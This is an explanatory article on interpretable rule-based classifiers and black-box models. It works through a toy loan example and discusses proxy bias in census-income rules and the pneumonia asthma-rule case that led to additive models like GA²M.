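# Interpretable rule-based classifiers and black-box models: what readable rules reveal, and what they cost in accuracy and fairness

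## What rule-based classifiers and black-box models are

A classifier is a procedure that sorts cases into a fixed set of classes. Banks use classifiers to separate applicants who will probably repay a loan from those who probably won't, and hospitals use them to identify high-risk patients. A rule-based classifier sorts cases using IF-THEN conditions that a person can read. A black-box model produces its answers in a way that people cannot follow, either because it is too complex or because its owner keeps it secret.

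Both kinds usually come from machine learning, in which an algorithm searches past cases with known outcomes for patterns that should also hold for new ones. Research on learning rules from data goes back to the 1970s, as *On Trustworthy Rule-Based Models and Explanations* (2025) recounts, so readable models are not a recent reaction to neural networks. They matter more now that courts, welfare offices and clinics act on classifiers' outputs. A person flagged by a classifier may want to know the reason and dispute it.

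An invented example with ten loan applicants can show how these models work. A bank has lent to all ten and knows who repaid.

| Applicant | Low income | Missed payments | New job | District | Ethnic group | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | yes | yes | yes | South | B | did not repay |
| 2 | yes | no | yes | North | A | did not repay |
| 3 | yes | yes | no | South | B | repaid |
| 4 | yes | no | no | North | A | repaid |
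| 5 | yes | no | no | South | B | repaid |
| 6 | no | yes | no | North | A | did not repay |
| 7 | no | yes | no | South | B | did not repay |
| 8 | no | no | yes | North | A | repaid |
| 9 | no | no | no | South | A | repaid |
| 10 | no | no | no | North | B | repaid |

The bank wants a model that predicts the last column from the four columns after the applicant's number, so that it can refuse future applicants who would not repay. The bank never gives the model anyone's ethnic group. Not repaying is the "positive" class, which in statistics means the outcome the model is meant to detect.

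### Four readable forms

A rule set is a collection of IF-THEN rules in no particular order:

```
IF low income AND new job              THEN refuse
IF higher income AND missed payments   THEN refuse
OTHERWISE                              approve
```

The last line is the default rule, which applies to everyone no other rule covers. This set classifies all ten applicants correctly. In a draft textbook chapter on *interpretable rules*, Christoph Molnar describes any single rule by its support, the share of cases that meet its condition, and its accuracy on those cases. The rule "IF missed payments THEN refuse" has a support of 40%, since it applies to four of the ten, and an accuracy of 75%, since three of those four did not repay. Adding "AND higher income" to the condition raises the accuracy to 100% but lowers the support to 20%, which is a typical trade-off.

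Rules in a set can also contradict each other, so the IF-THEN form does not by itself make a model easy to read. Suppose the bank had one rule refusing anyone with missed payments and another approving anyone with a low income and a settled job. Applicant 3 meets both conditions. The software has to break the tie, perhaps by a vote weighted by each rule's accuracy, and a reader who sees only the printed rules has not seen the whole model. *Probabilistic Truly Unordered Rule Sets*, a chapter of a Leiden University thesis, describes a learning method that avoids such hidden rankings of rules. *On Trustworthy Rule-Based Models and Explanations* reports contradictory and redundant rules in models from well-known toolkits.

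A rule list removes the contradiction by putting the rules in order. The first rule that applies to a case decides it:

```
IF low income AND settled job    THEN approve   (applicants 3, 4, 5)
ELSE IF missed payments          THEN refuse    (applicants 1, 6, 7)
ELSE IF low income               THEN refuse    (applicant 2)
ELSE                             approve        (applicants 8, 9, 10)
```

This list also classifies every applicant correctly. But each line depends on the lines above it. Someone who read only the third line would conclude that the bank turns away people on low incomes, even though three of the five applicants on low incomes get their loans.

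A decision tree arranges the same kind of condition as a series of branching questions, and each path through it ends in a "leaf" that holds the answer:

```
Low income?
   yes -> New job?           yes -> refuse    no -> approve
   no  -> Missed payments?   yes -> refuse    no -> approve
```

Rule lists and decision trees differ mostly in layout. In *Learning Certifiably Optimal Rule Lists for Categorical Data*, Angelino, Larus-Stone and colleagues (2017) point out that every rule list is a decision tree and that any tree has an equivalent list.

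Points-based scores, such as those used in hospital checklists, are closely related to rule-based classifiers. For example, a lender could give applicants two points for missed payments, one for a low income and one for a new job, and refuse anyone with two points or more. A clerk could calculate these scores on paper. Applicant 1 scores four, applicant 3 scores three, applicants 2, 6 and 7 score two, applicants 4, 5 and 8 score one, and the remaining two score zero. With this cutoff, the lender wrongly refuses applicant 3.

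### Complexity and secrecy

A random forest also consists of decision trees. It grows hundreds of them, each on a random sample of the applicants and with a random choice of inputs, and takes the majority answer. Boosted trees are grown one after another, each correcting the errors left by the sum of the earlier trees. A person can read a single tree from either model, but can't keep several hundred in mind and work out how their answers add up for one applicant. Neural networks are even harder to follow. They multiply the inputs by learned weights in layer after layer, and a single prediction can involve millions of multiplications, as Molnar notes in the chapter *Methods Overview*.

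The border between interpretable and black-box models is blurry, as Molnar says. If every tree in a boosted model is limited to one question, the model is a sum of separate effects, one per input, which a person can plot and inspect. The explainable boosting machine (EBM) uses this structure, adding up one curve per input and a few two-input terms. Conversely, a rule list with 500 lines is too long to grasp as a whole, though a reader can still follow any one applicant's path through it.

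A model can also be a black box because it is secret. If the bank withheld the four-line rule list above, applicants could not see how it decided, even though the rules are easy to follow. The PHG Foundation (2024), a health-policy think tank, likewise distinguishes models that are incomprehensible from models that are merely unavailable. Jenna Burrell's article *How the machine thinks* (2016) adds technical illiteracy as another source of opacity. A model may be open and simple enough for a specialist to understand, while the person it affects cannot read code. A court can order a secret model to be disclosed, and training can help with illiteracy, but publishing all the weights of a neural network leaves it about as unreadable as before.

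An interpretable model has a structure that a person can read, so it needs no separate explanation. Owners of black-box models often offer a post-hoc explanation instead, which is an approximate account of the model's behaviour produced after training. For instance, an analyst might fit a small decision tree to a neural network's answers and show the tree to applicants. The tree describes the network only where the two agree, and the computer scientist Cynthia Rudin argues in *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions* (2018) that they can never agree completely.

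### How an algorithm learns rules

Most tree-learning algorithms are greedy, meaning that they choose the split that helps most at each step and never revise it. On the loan table, a greedy algorithm splits first on missed payments, because three of the four people with missed payments failed to repay, compared with one of the six without. Low income looks useless as a first split, because two of the five applicants in each income group failed to repay.

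Yet the perfect four-leaf tree above begins with that question. A tree that starts with missed payments makes at least two errors whatever its second questions are, and the greedy algorithm needs six leaves to classify everyone correctly. *Decision Trees*, a university course text, calls greedy choices short-sighted and warns that they can produce bigger trees than necessary.

Rule lists have their own greedy method, sequential covering. The algorithm picks one good rule, removes every case it covers, and repeats the search on the remaining cases. The classic algorithms RIPPER and CN2 work this way, and *Learning High Coverage Discriminative Parsimonious Rulesets* (2026) contrasts them with methods that optimise a whole rule set against one global objective. Suppose the algorithm always picks the rule that covers the most non-payers. Its first rule is "IF missed payments THEN refuse", which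 covers applicants 1, 3, 6 and 7. Among the other six, a second rule based on low income and a new job covers only applicant 2. The resulting list has two rules and makes one error, because the first rule wrongly refuses applicant 3. A different criterion, such as picking only rules that are never wrong, would have avoided this error, but no such criterion is safe on every dataset.

The alternative is to say in advance what a good list is and then search for the best one. Angelino and colleagues score a rule list *d* like this:

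R(*d*) = share of cases misclassified + λ × number of rules

The default rule doesn't count towards the number of rules. A penalty, λ (lambda), is added for each rule. At λ = 0.01, an extra rule is worth having only if it corrects more than 1% of the cases. One candidate list for the bank is "refuse anyone with missed payments, approve the rest", which has one rule and gets applicants 2 and 3 wrong. Another is the two rules of the rule set above, read in order. The baseline is a list with no rules, which approves everybody.

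| Rule list | Errors | Rules | R at λ = 0.01 | R at λ = 0.25 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Approve everyone | 4 of 10 | 0 | 0.40 | 0.40 |
| Refuse for missed payments | 2 of 10 | 1 | 0.20 + 0.01 = 0.21 | 0.20 + 0.25 = 0.45 |
| Refuse for low income and new job, or for higher income and missed payments | 0 of 10 | 2 | 0 + 0.02 = 0.02 | 0 + 0.50 = 0.50 |

A small penalty on length strongly favours the accurate two-rule list, while a large enough one favours the list that has learned nothing from the data. Someone has to choose the size of the penalty, λ, because the data do not determine it, and that choice sets how much accuracy the model will give up to stay short. Some penalty is sensible even for a bank that does not care about readability, since a long enough list can memorise its training cases and then fail on the next applicant.

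Finding the list with the lowest score is hard because there are so many lists. A hundred candidate conditions give more than nine billion ordered lists of five. Angelino and colleagues' algorithm, CORELS, uses branch and bound to discard whole families of lists without examining their members. Suppose λ is 0.01 and the search has already found the two-rule list with its score of 0.02. Any list that begins with "IF missed payments THEN refuse" misclassifies applicant 3, and no later rule can correct this, because the first rule that applies is final. Every such list therefore scores at least 0.10 + 0.01 = 0.11, which is worse than 0.02, so the algorithm can discard them all.

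On datasets with hundreds of candidate rules and thousands of cases, CORELS generally found the best list within seconds and proved it was the best within about ten minutes. The proof covers only the training data and the candidate rules the user supplied, so the list may not be the best for new cases.

For trees, the same kind of objective counts leaves instead of rules. Babbar, McTavish and colleagues (2025), in *Near-Optimal Decision Trees in a SPLIT Second*, cite earlier comparisons in which greedy trees were less accurate than optimal ones by one to two percentage points on average, and by as much as ten on some datasets. Studies that use only greedy trees will therefore tend to overstate how much accuracy readable models lose. Babbar and colleagues also found that most of the loss from greedy splitting occurs near the root of a tree, as it does on the loan table, and little occurs near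 the leaves. Their method, SPLIT, searches the first few levels exactly and finishes greedily, which makes it over a hundred times faster than the leading exact methods with almost no loss of performance.

Even an exact search usually leaves more than one acceptable model. The three-rule list and the two-rule list both classify all ten applicants correctly, and at λ = 0.01 their scores differ by only 0.01. The Rashomon set is the set of all models in a class that score within a small margin of the best one. It is named after the film in which witnesses give incompatible accounts of the same killing. Applicant 1 is refused a loan under both lists, but under one the reason is a low income and a new job, and under the other it is missed payments. Each reason accurately describes how its list classifies the applicant, so an applicant who wanted to contest the decision would need a different argument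 for each list.

### Measuring errors

People can test a model without reading it. *Classification*, a chapter of the fairness textbook by Solon Barocas, Moritz Hardt and Arvind Narayanan, defines the usual measures using only predictions and outcomes. These measures therefore apply to a neural network, a secret score or a clerk's hunch, if the tester knows the actual outcomes.

The measures are calculated from four counts, together called a confusion matrix. The points-based score shows how the measures change when the bank raises its cut-off from two points to three.

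| | Refuse at 2 points or more | Refuse at 3 points or more |
|---|---|---|
| Non-payers refused (true positives) | 4 | 1 |
| Repayers refused (false positives) | 1 | 1 |
| Non-payers approved (false negatives) | 0 | 3 |
| Repayers approved (true negatives) | 5 | 5 |
| Accuracy | 9/10 = 90% | 6/10 = 60% |
| False positive rate | 1/6 = 17% | 1/6 = 17% |
| False discovery rate | 1/5 = 20% | 1/2 = 50% |
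| F1 | 8/9 = 0.89 | 2/6 = 0.33 |

Accuracy is the share of all cases that the model gets right. It overstates how good a model is when the outcome is rare. Approving everyone is 60% accurate in this example, and would be 99% accurate if only one applicant in a hundred failed to repay.

The false positive rate and the false discovery rate are easy to confuse, and much public argument about algorithms comes from confusing them. The false positive rate is the number of people the bank wrongly refuses divided by the number it should not refuse, which is six here. The false discovery rate is the number of people the bank wrongly refuses divided by the total number it refuses. Moving the cut-off leaves the false positive rate at 17% but raises the false discovery rate from 20% to 50%.

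F1 combines precision (the share of refusals that are correct) and recall (the share of non-payers whom the bank refuses). It equals twice the true positives, divided by twice the true positives plus both kinds of error. F1 ignores true negatives, so a model cannot get a high F1 by approving everyone.

AUC ("area under the curve") measures how well a score ranks cases, independently of any cut-off. It is the probability that a random positive case scores above a random negative one, so 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. Four non-payers and six repayers make 24 pairs. The non-payer has more points in 21 of them (the three exceptions all involve applicant 3), so the AUC is 21/24, or 0.875.

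### Bias, underfitting and proxies

"Bias" has two largely unrelated meanings in this field. In public debate it means an unfair disparity, a systematic difference in how a model treats groups of people. Statisticians also use it for the error that arises when a model is too simple for the pattern in the data, which is more clearly called "underfitting." A model can have either problem without the other. The list that approves everyone underfits badly, getting four of the ten applicants wrong, but its errors are split evenly between groups A and B. A large network trained on the past decisions of a loan officer who turned away people from the South may reproduce those decisions perfectly, and so be heavily biased against Southerners without underfitting.

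Four of the South's five applicants belong to group B, and four of the North's five belong to group A, so guessing ethnic group from district would be right eight times out of ten. District is therefore a proxy, an input that carries information about a protected trait. Suppose the officer adds a rule by hand: IF low income AND South THEN refuse. The rule refuses applicants 1, 3 and 5. Applicants 4 and 5 have the same income band, payment record and job status, and both repaid, but only applicant 4 gets the loan. Across the table, the rule refuses two of the three repayers in group B and none of the three in group A, even though ethnicity is not an input to the bank's model.

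District does not help to predict repayment here, since two of five applicants in each district failed to repay. *Proxy Discrimination in Data-Driven Systems* (2017) cites a similar real case, Griggs v. Duke Power Co. The company required a high-school diploma for better positions, though the diploma had little to do with competence in those jobs, and the requirement discriminated against Black employees.

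Removing the protected trait from the inputs is therefore a weak safeguard, since a model can infer it from the inputs that remain. Stanford's course text *Fairness in Algorithmic Decision-Making* describes inspecting the feature list as the easiest check to do but the hardest to defend. Removing the district as well would fix this table, but real datasets may have hundreds of inputs. *Classification* shows that many weak signals, such as visits to particular websites, can together identify a group with high accuracy.

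Reading a model and testing its outcomes reveal different problems. Someone who reads the officer's rule can see that the district counts against people on low incomes, but needs to know the city or have the data to see that this affects group B. A tester who has everyone's ethnic group and outcome can find the gap between two in three and none in three without seeing the rule, but cannot tell which input caused it. An audit, which is a systematic check of a model's rules, data or outcomes, is stronger when it can include both reading and testing.

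### Three claims in dispute

The debate over using rule-based classifiers for serious decisions is mostly about three claims. One is that readable rules expose bias. In practice, this is true only if someone reading the rules can find disparities that outcome tests would miss, or find them sooner. The officer's rule suggests that proxies will make this harder than it sounds.

The second claim is that readable rules are less accurate than black-box models. Rudin calls this trade-off a myth for data with meaningful inputs, while others take it for granted. The fair comparison is between the best readable model and the best black box on cases that were not used to build either one. Any loss of accuracy may be larger for some groups than for others.

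The third is that readable rules make human oversight work, so that a person can check and overturn the system's decisions. That person needs time, knowledge and authority, and readable rules can supply only some of the knowledge. A clerk with two minutes per file and no power to reverse a refusal gains very little from them.

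## Income rules learned from census data

Computer scientists often compare classifiers on a dataset called "adult", which contains records of 48,842 people from mid-1990s US census data. Each record includes a person's age, education, occupation, marital status, weekly working hours, gender and country of origin. The task is to predict whether the person earned more than $50,000 a year, which would be over $100,000 in today's money. About a quarter did, and men were far more likely to than women. A model that learns this data well will probably learn something about gender too, so the dataset is a simple test of whether readable rules make such a pattern visible.

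Perreault, Inoue and colleagues (2025), in *Neural Logic Networks for Interpretable Classification*, trained a neural network on the Adult census dataset and converted it into IF-THEN rules. They found that a person's gender or country of origin sometimes decides whether the rules class them as a high earner.

### From a network to rules

A neural logic network (NLN) uses AND and OR operations instead of the weighted sums in an ordinary neural network, whose weights mean little to a reader. Its first layer consists of AND nodes, each of which becomes one rule. The second layer joins the rules with OR, so a person is assigned to a class if at least one of that class's rules applies.

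In each rule, every condition has a weight between −1 and 1. A weight of 0.80 for "married" represents an 80% probability that the rule requires people to be married. A negative weight means that the rule probably requires the opposite, and a weight of zero means that the condition is irrelevant. The AND node multiplies together one factor for each condition. If *c* is 1 for a person who meets the condition and 0 for a person who doesn't, the factors are:

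- 1 − *w* × (1 − *c*) for a positive weight *w*
- 1 − |*w*| × *c* for a negative weight *w*

Suppose a rule for high incomes has weights of 0.80 for being married, −0.65 for working part-time and 0.15 for being born in the US. (The rule is invented, but the weights come from a toy example by Perreault and colleagues.)

| Person | Factor for married | Factor for part-time | Factor for US-born | Output | Output with weights 1, −1, 0 |
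|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Married, full-time, born abroad | 1 | 1 | 0.85 | 0.85 | 1 |
| Single, full-time, born in the US | 0.20 | 1 | 1 | 0.20 | 0 |
| Married, part-time, born in the US | 1 | 0.35 | 1 | 0.35 | 0 |

The rule is hard to put into words with the original weights, but with the rounded weights in the last column it becomes "IF married AND NOT part-time THEN high earner".

Training starts from 128 random rules. Gradient descent, the standard training method for neural networks, adjusts the weights to reduce the error, and a penalty on their total size pushes unneeded weights towards zero. When a rule stops contributing, the algorithm replaces it with a new random one. Learning is difficult because the AND nodes multiply so many factors. A hundred factors of 0.9, for example, multiply to about 0.00003, so changing any one weight hardly affects the output.

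After training, the algorithm rounds every weight to −1, 0 or 1. It starts with the largest weights in a layer, tries each one at zero and at full strength, and keeps the value that gives the lower error on the training data. The 0.15 weight for being born in the US could therefore become 0, which drops country of origin from the rule, or 1, which makes being born in the US a requirement.

The algorithm then readjusts the cut-offs for inputs such as age and working hours, and prunes the rules by deleting weights until any further deletion would increase the error. Finally, it gives each rule a probability, the share of people covered by the rule who belong to the class it predicts. A rule might be right about only 70% of them because income also depends on things the census didn't record.

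NLNs work very well when the data follow rules. Perreault and colleagues trained them on finished games of tic-tac-toe to tell whether X had won, and the networks recovered exactly the eight winning lines. On a set of 400 kidney patients, four rules classified everyone correctly. Incomes don't follow a short list of rules, and Perreault and colleagues acknowledge that their method often performs poorly on such data.

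### What the rules show about gender

Perreault and colleagues describe the income rules without printing them. Elhadri, Schlötterer and Seifert (2025), in *XNNTAB*, do print some rules from a different model of the same data. They first train an ordinary neural network. A second network, called a sparse autoencoder, then re-expresses its internal activity as a list of separate features, and a rule-learning algorithm looks for a simple description of the people who activate each feature strongly. One of these descriptions is:

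```
female AND aged 18 or under AND works 24 hours a week or less
```

This model has clearly picked up on gender, but the description covers only 236 (24%) of the 978 people who strongly activate the feature. The model also multiplies each feature by a weight before adding them up, so readers need the weight to know how much the feature matters and in which direction. An average decision on this data involves about 29 active features. In an NLN the rules are the model itself, but here they are partly a post-hoc explanation, as Elhadri and colleagues accept.

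Testing can also reveal this sort of bias, even in a black-box model. Because the adult data records everyone's gender, a tester could switch it in each record, leave everything else alone, and count how many predictions change. Rules also show the circumstances in which gender changes the prediction, such as being young and working part-time, which a tester would otherwise have to find by trial and error.

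### Why deleting the gender column may not help

If a rule mentions gender, deleting the gender column and training again does not remove the gender information for husbands and wives, because the adult data also has a "relationship" column whose values include "Husband" and "Wife".

Marital status is a subtler proxy for sex. Several rules in *XNNTAB* depend on it, including one that covers 11,625 people who are unmarried, have no bachelor's degree and have capital gains of at most $8,028. Husbands outnumber wives in the adult data by about eight to one, so a model that favours married people will mostly favour men. It would treat a husband and a wife with otherwise identical records the same, but class a much larger share of men than of women as high earners.

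Deleting the gender column can even make an audit harder, because the word "female" disappears from the rules while much of the disparity stays.

### Discovering a bias or adopting it

Perreault and colleagues write in their impact statement that they expect any biases in a dataset to show up in the rules, including harmful stereotypes about race, religion, gender or sexuality. The owner of the data can then discover a bias that would have stayed hidden inside an ordinary neural network. But the owner may also notice that the discriminatory rules are accurate and start using them to decide who gets a loan, for example.

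A rule that describes the data accurately can still be unfair as a basis for decisions. Women in the 1990s earned less than men, so a rule that predicts lower incomes for some women may be accurate. A bank that refused loans based on that rule would penalize women because employers had paid them less. An IF-THEN rule is also easy to adopt, since a loan officer could follow it as written.

This is a weaker argument for black-box models than it may seem, because a bank that trained one on the same data could refuse the same women without anyone seeing the rule. If the rules are readable, the bank can't plausibly say it didn't know about the problem. Whether it then fixes the problem depends on its incentives and on who else can see the rules.

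The authors propose publishing the classifier and its rules so that the people subject to the rules can audit them. They also want domain experts to check every rule, whether or not it looks discriminatory. At best, the experts might learn something new about their subject, and they might also stop the use of rules that reflect coincidences in a small or unrepresentative dataset. Experts would easily see that income rules from the mid-1990s may be out of date, since wages and women's employment have changed a great deal.

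### How readable the income rules are

This remedy works only if people can read what the owner publishes. Perreault and colleagues compare NLN with two other rule learners. One builds a decision diagram, which is like a decision tree except that its branches can rejoin. The other, the Rule-based Representation Learner (RRL), gives each rule a weight and adds up the weights of the rules that apply. The figures below are averages for the adult data, and the last column is the product of the previous two.

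| Model | Number of rules | Average rule size | Approximate total size |
|---|---|---|---|
| Decision diagram | 5.6 | 2.55 | 14 |
| NLN | 69.2 | 22.53 | 1,560 |
| RRL | 3,643.6 | 5.66 | 20,600 |

At ten seconds per element, a person would need less than three minutes to read the decision diagram, more than four hours for the NLN and about 57 hours for RRL. This slightly overstates the time for NLN, because a condition such as "works in one of these eight occupations" adds eight to a rule's size but is easy to read. The adult data has only 14 inputs, so a rule of size 22 must contain some long lists or several cut-offs for the same input. Even so, few loan applicants would read 69 such rules.

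An auditor could still search the rules for the word "female", which would take seconds even with RRL. Direct uses of gender are therefore quite easy to find in published rules, however many there are, but its overall effect is much harder to see. A woman who fails one rule because of her gender may qualify under another, so the auditor would have to run the whole set on real records to find out how many women lose out.

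A single rule does not always decide the classification, because the OR node combines the rules' probabilities. If two rules with probabilities of 0.5 and 0.4 fully apply to someone, the output is 1 − (0.5 × 0.6) = 0.7. With a cut-off of 0.6, neither rule alone would classify the person as a high earner, but the two together would. A reader therefore needs the probabilities and the cut-off, as well as the rules, to work out how someone would be classified.

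### Two ways of calculating F1

The loss in accuracy is harder to determine from the paper. Perreault and colleagues report F1 scores on the adult data of 60.5 for the decision diagram, 65.4 for NLN, 80.3 for RRL and 70.5 for XGBoost, a widely used program for boosted trees and one of the strongest black-box methods. These figures put RRL about ten points ahead of XGBoost, but Elhadri and colleagues report a score of 81.5 for XGBoost on the same data.

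The likely reason is that there are two ways to calculate F1. One uses only the positive class, here high earners. The other, macro F1, averages the scores for each class. The two results differ greatly when one class is much easier to predict than the other. Elhadri and colleagues use macro F1.

Suppose 240 people in a group of 1,000 are high earners, and a model flags 210 people, 160 of them correctly. It makes 50 false positives and 80 false negatives, and correctly leaves 710 people unflagged.

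| Measure | Calculation | Score |
|---|---|---|
| F1 for high earners | 320 / (320 + 50 + 80) | 71.1 |
| F1 for everyone else | 1,420 / (1,420 + 50 + 80) | 91.6 |
| Macro F1 | (71.1 + 91.6) / 2 | 81.4 |

The same predictions therefore score either 71 or 81, almost exactly the two published figures for XGBoost. RRL's score of 80.3 looks like a macro F1. RRL's developers scored both models that way and got 80.4 for RRL and 80.6 for XGBoost.

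If this is right, RRL has no real lead over XGBoost, and the gap between RRL and NLN is much smaller than it looks. A model that scores 65.4 on high earners has a macro F1 of about 77 if it makes equal numbers of false positives and false negatives. On the same assumption, the decision diagram, with its five or six short rules, would score about 74, roughly seven points below XGBoost. Elhadri and colleagues, who scored all their own models the same way, reported 78.7 for a single decision tree, less than three points behind XGBoost. But accurate trees can be large, so the tree may be harder to read than the diagram.

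### Different rules from the same data

An NLN begins with random weights and replaces failed rules with random ones, so training it twice on the same data can produce two different sets of rules. In one early test on tic-tac-toe, Perreault and colleagues trained a model that had perfect accuracy but had learned only the three rows and three columns, not the diagonals. In place of each diagonal, it had a rule that X wins if no O is on that diagonal.

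This is true of every finished game, although it sounds wrong. Any winning line for O includes a square on each diagonal, so O can't have won if one diagonal contains no O. If the board is full, that diagonal must be all Xs, so X has won. If the board isn't full, the game ended because somebody won, and it can only be X. The two versions of the rule give different results only for unfinished games, which weren't in the data. For example, the second version would classify an empty board as a win for X.

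Income rules can vary between runs because gender, marital status and relationship carry overlapping information. One run may produce a rule that mentions women, while another produces an equally accurate rule about wives or unmarried people. Both rule sets would belong to the Rashomon set of nearly equally good models, but they could still disagree about particular individuals, especially people unlike those in the training data.

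In tests using ten random starting points on each of five datasets, which did not include adult, accuracy often varied more between starting points than between versions of the algorithm. The paper describes alternative rule sets as a possible source of insight, as with the diagonals, but warns that different users could draw different conclusions from the same data.

This variation can both help and undermine an audit. An owner who finds a rule about gender can retrain the model and look for an equally accurate set of rules without it, though the new set may rely on proxies for gender. A less honest owner could train fifty models and publish the one that looks most innocent. Auditors therefore need to check the exact rules in use, and check again whenever the owner retrains the model.

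## Pneumonia risk and the asthma rule

Acting on an accurate rule can be dangerous as well as unfair. In the best-known example, a US research project in the mid-1990s trained several kinds of model to predict which pneumonia patients would die. The aim was to admit high-risk patients to hospital and treat the others at home, which costs less and spares them the dangers of a hospital stay. One model, a rule learner, produced a rule that patients with asthma were less likely to die than other patients.

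Caruana, Lou and colleagues (2015), in *Intelligible Models for HealthCare*, explain how this happened. Asthma makes pneumonia more dangerous, so hospitals usually sent pneumonia patients with asthma straight to intensive care. The treatment worked so well that they died at a lower rate than patients overall, about 11% of whom died. Suppose, for illustration, that 20% of asthma patients would die with ordinary care but only 6% die in intensive care. The records would contain only the 6%, so a model trained on them would class asthma patients as low-risk. A hospital that followed the model would send them home without the treatment that had kept their risk low.

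Testing the model on new patients from the same hospitals would not reveal the error, because those asthma patients went to intensive care too. The asthma rule would even improve the model's score. Caruana (2017) later argued that even a model with an AUC of 0.95, trained on a million patients, would be unsafe until a human expert had understood and edited it.

### The patients and the rules

In *An evaluation of machine-learning methods for predicting pneumonia mortality*, Cooper, Aliferis and colleagues (1997) used data on 14,199 adults in 78 US hospitals, with 46 inputs such as age, blood tests and existing diseases. They trained their models on 9,847 of the patients and tested them on the other 4,352.

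Everyone in the data was a hospital patient. To use the models to decide who could stay at home, the researchers had to assume that patients who did very well in hospital would also do well at home. *The Use of Misclassification Costs To Learn Rule-based Decision Support Models* (Ambrosino, Buchanan and colleagues, 1995) states this assumption explicitly, and it is false for asthma patients. A careful reader could therefore have predicted this kind of error from the study design, though not which patients it would affect. Sending patients home at random would have produced better data, but Cooper and colleagues point out that it would have been unethical.

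The rule learner first generated a large number of rules, such as "IF age under 23 AND blood oxygen above 47.5 THEN low risk". A second program then chose a subset of them, counting a missed death as more costly than a false alarm. Ambrosino and colleagues varied the ratio between the two costs, with these results on the test patients:

| Cost of a missed death (false alarm = 1) | Patients classed as low-risk | Deaths among them | Accuracy |
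|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4,305 | 422 | 90% |
| 10 | 2,926 | 88 | 74% |
| 30 | 1,521 | 15 | 45% |

The most accurate of these models would have sent home 422 of the 451 patients who died. The doctors on the project wanted a death rate of about 1% in the low-risk group, and the least accurate model in the table achieves that rate.

The six rule sets that Cooper and colleagues tested in 1997 had between 90 and 427 rules each, with conflicts between rules settled by voting. Someone noticed the asthma rule despite the number of rules, but Caruana and colleagues don't say who. The papers from the 1990s don't print the rule, so the story depends on Caruana and colleagues' later account, though Caruana had worked on the original project.

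### Why the researchers rejected the neural network

The project's neural networks were its most accurate models, but the researchers decided not to use them on patients. They reasoned that if the rule learner had picked up the asthma pattern, the networks must have too. They could have fixed that error, for example by retraining a network without the asthma patients, but they worried that a network might contain similar errors nobody knew about. Caruana and colleagues give the hypothetical example of pregnant women, who might also get aggressive treatment and so look low-risk.

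The researchers instead chose logistic regression, which multiplies each input by a weight and adds up the results. This model also gave asthma a negative weight, which lowered the predicted risk, but anyone could see the weight and change it to zero or a positive number.

It is less clear how much accuracy they gave up. Caruana and colleagues cite an AUC of 0.86 for the neural network and 0.77 for logistic regression. *Predicting dire outcomes of patients with community acquired pneumonia* (Cooper, Abraham and colleagues, 2005) reports matching figures for a smaller dataset of 2,287 patients, some of whom had stayed at home. Its models predicted any "dire outcome", including death, severe complications and some admissions to intensive care.

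| Model | AUC for dire outcomes |
|---|---|
| Neural network | 0.863 |
| 35 rules | 0.851 |
| Logistic regression, trained on 1,601 patients | 0.774 |
| Logistic regression, trained on 1,200 patients | 0.828 |

Logistic regression got worse with more data, possibly because of how the researchers selected its inputs, so the well-known nine-point gap between it and the neural network is partly an artifact of one training run. The rules were 0.012 behind the network, a difference that was not statistically significant. On the larger dataset, the error rates of all eight models were within one percentage point of each other.

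The 2005 paper estimates that following the neural network instead of doctors' actual decisions would have cut admissions from 59% to 43% of patients and saved about $1.5 billion a year nationally. The paper has no such estimate for the 35 rules, which might have saved nearly as much.

### A model made of curves

Two decades later, Caruana and colleagues returned to the 14,199 patients with a model that they hoped would be as accurate as a black box and as easy to correct as logistic regression. It is a generalized additive model with pairwise interactions, or GA²M:

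g(E[*y*]) = β₀ + Σ *f*ⱼ(*x*ⱼ) + Σ *f*ᵢⱼ(*x*ᵢ, *x*ⱼ)

Here E[*y*] is the patient's probability of dying, *p*, and g converts it to log odds, ln(*p*/(1 − *p*)). The baseline β₀ is the same for every patient. Each *f*ⱼ is a curve that gives the points to add or subtract for one input, such as age. Each *f*ᵢⱼ does the same for a pair of inputs, such as age and cancer. Logistic regression is the special case in which every curve is a straight line and there are no pair terms.

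A baseline of −2.2 corresponds to a risk of about 10%. The age curve adds 0.35 points at age 86, and a fever above 41.5°C adds at least 1 point. An 86-year-old with such a fever and otherwise average values would score −2.2 + 0.35 + 1 = −0.85, which corresponds to a risk of about 30%.

Each single-input term appears as a line graph, with the input on the horizontal axis and the points on the vertical axis. Each pair term appears as a heat map. Caruana and colleagues trained the model on 100 random resamples of the patients and used the variation across resamples to draw error bars. The final model has 56 terms, one for each of the 46 inputs and ten for pairs of inputs, out of 1,035 possible pairs.

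They also tested the method on a much larger problem, predicting which patients would return to hospital within 30 days of discharge. This dataset had 195,901 training patients and 3,956 inputs. The AUCs were:

| Model | Pneumonia deaths | Readmission |
|---|---|---|
| Logistic regression | 0.843 | 0.752 |
| Additive model without pairs | 0.854 | 0.780 |
| GA²M | 0.858 | 0.783 |
| Random forest | 0.846 | 0.767 |
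| LogitBoost (a boosting method) | 0.849 | 0.784 |

GA²M, the readable model, performed best on pneumonia and practically tied for first on readmission. The comparison did not include a neural network, but Caruana and colleagues report that the old network beat logistic regression by about 0.02 AUC on the pneumonia data, which would make it roughly equal to GA²M. Much of GA²M's lead seems to come from the detailed shape of its curves. Its AUC fell by about 0.01 when the researchers replaced exact values with ranges chosen by medical experts, such as ages 40 to 54.

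The readmission model has over 4,000 terms, far too many to read, but a doctor can sort them by how much each adds to one patient's risk. For a patient with a 93% predicted chance of readmission, the top four terms were all counts of earlier hospital stays, including 19 in the past year. The sorted list explains one prediction well, but it would not reveal a mistaken curve that matters only to other patients.

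### Other odd patterns in the plots

The new model learned the asthma pattern again. It also lowered the predicted risk for people with chronic lung disease or a history of chest pain. Caruana and colleagues suspect the same cause, since these patients may also get earlier and more aggressive care. The 1990s project had not recognized the lung disease or chest pain problems, so the researchers' fear of unknown errors was reasonable.

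The heart rate curve showed high risk for very slow and very fast hearts but did not distinguish between rates from 40 to 120. No patient had a recorded rate in that range because the database entered normal values as zero, and 91% of patients had a zero. The plot led the researchers back to a note in their own project's 1997 paper, which explained that zero could mean either normal or missing.

### From GA²M to the explainable boosting machine

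The statisticians Trevor Hastie and Robert Tibshirani introduced additive models in the 1980s, according to *Pushing the Boundaries of Interpretability* (2025). Early versions usually fitted smooth curves called splines. Caruana and colleagues found that splines missed detail in the pneumonia data, and built their curves from small decision trees instead.

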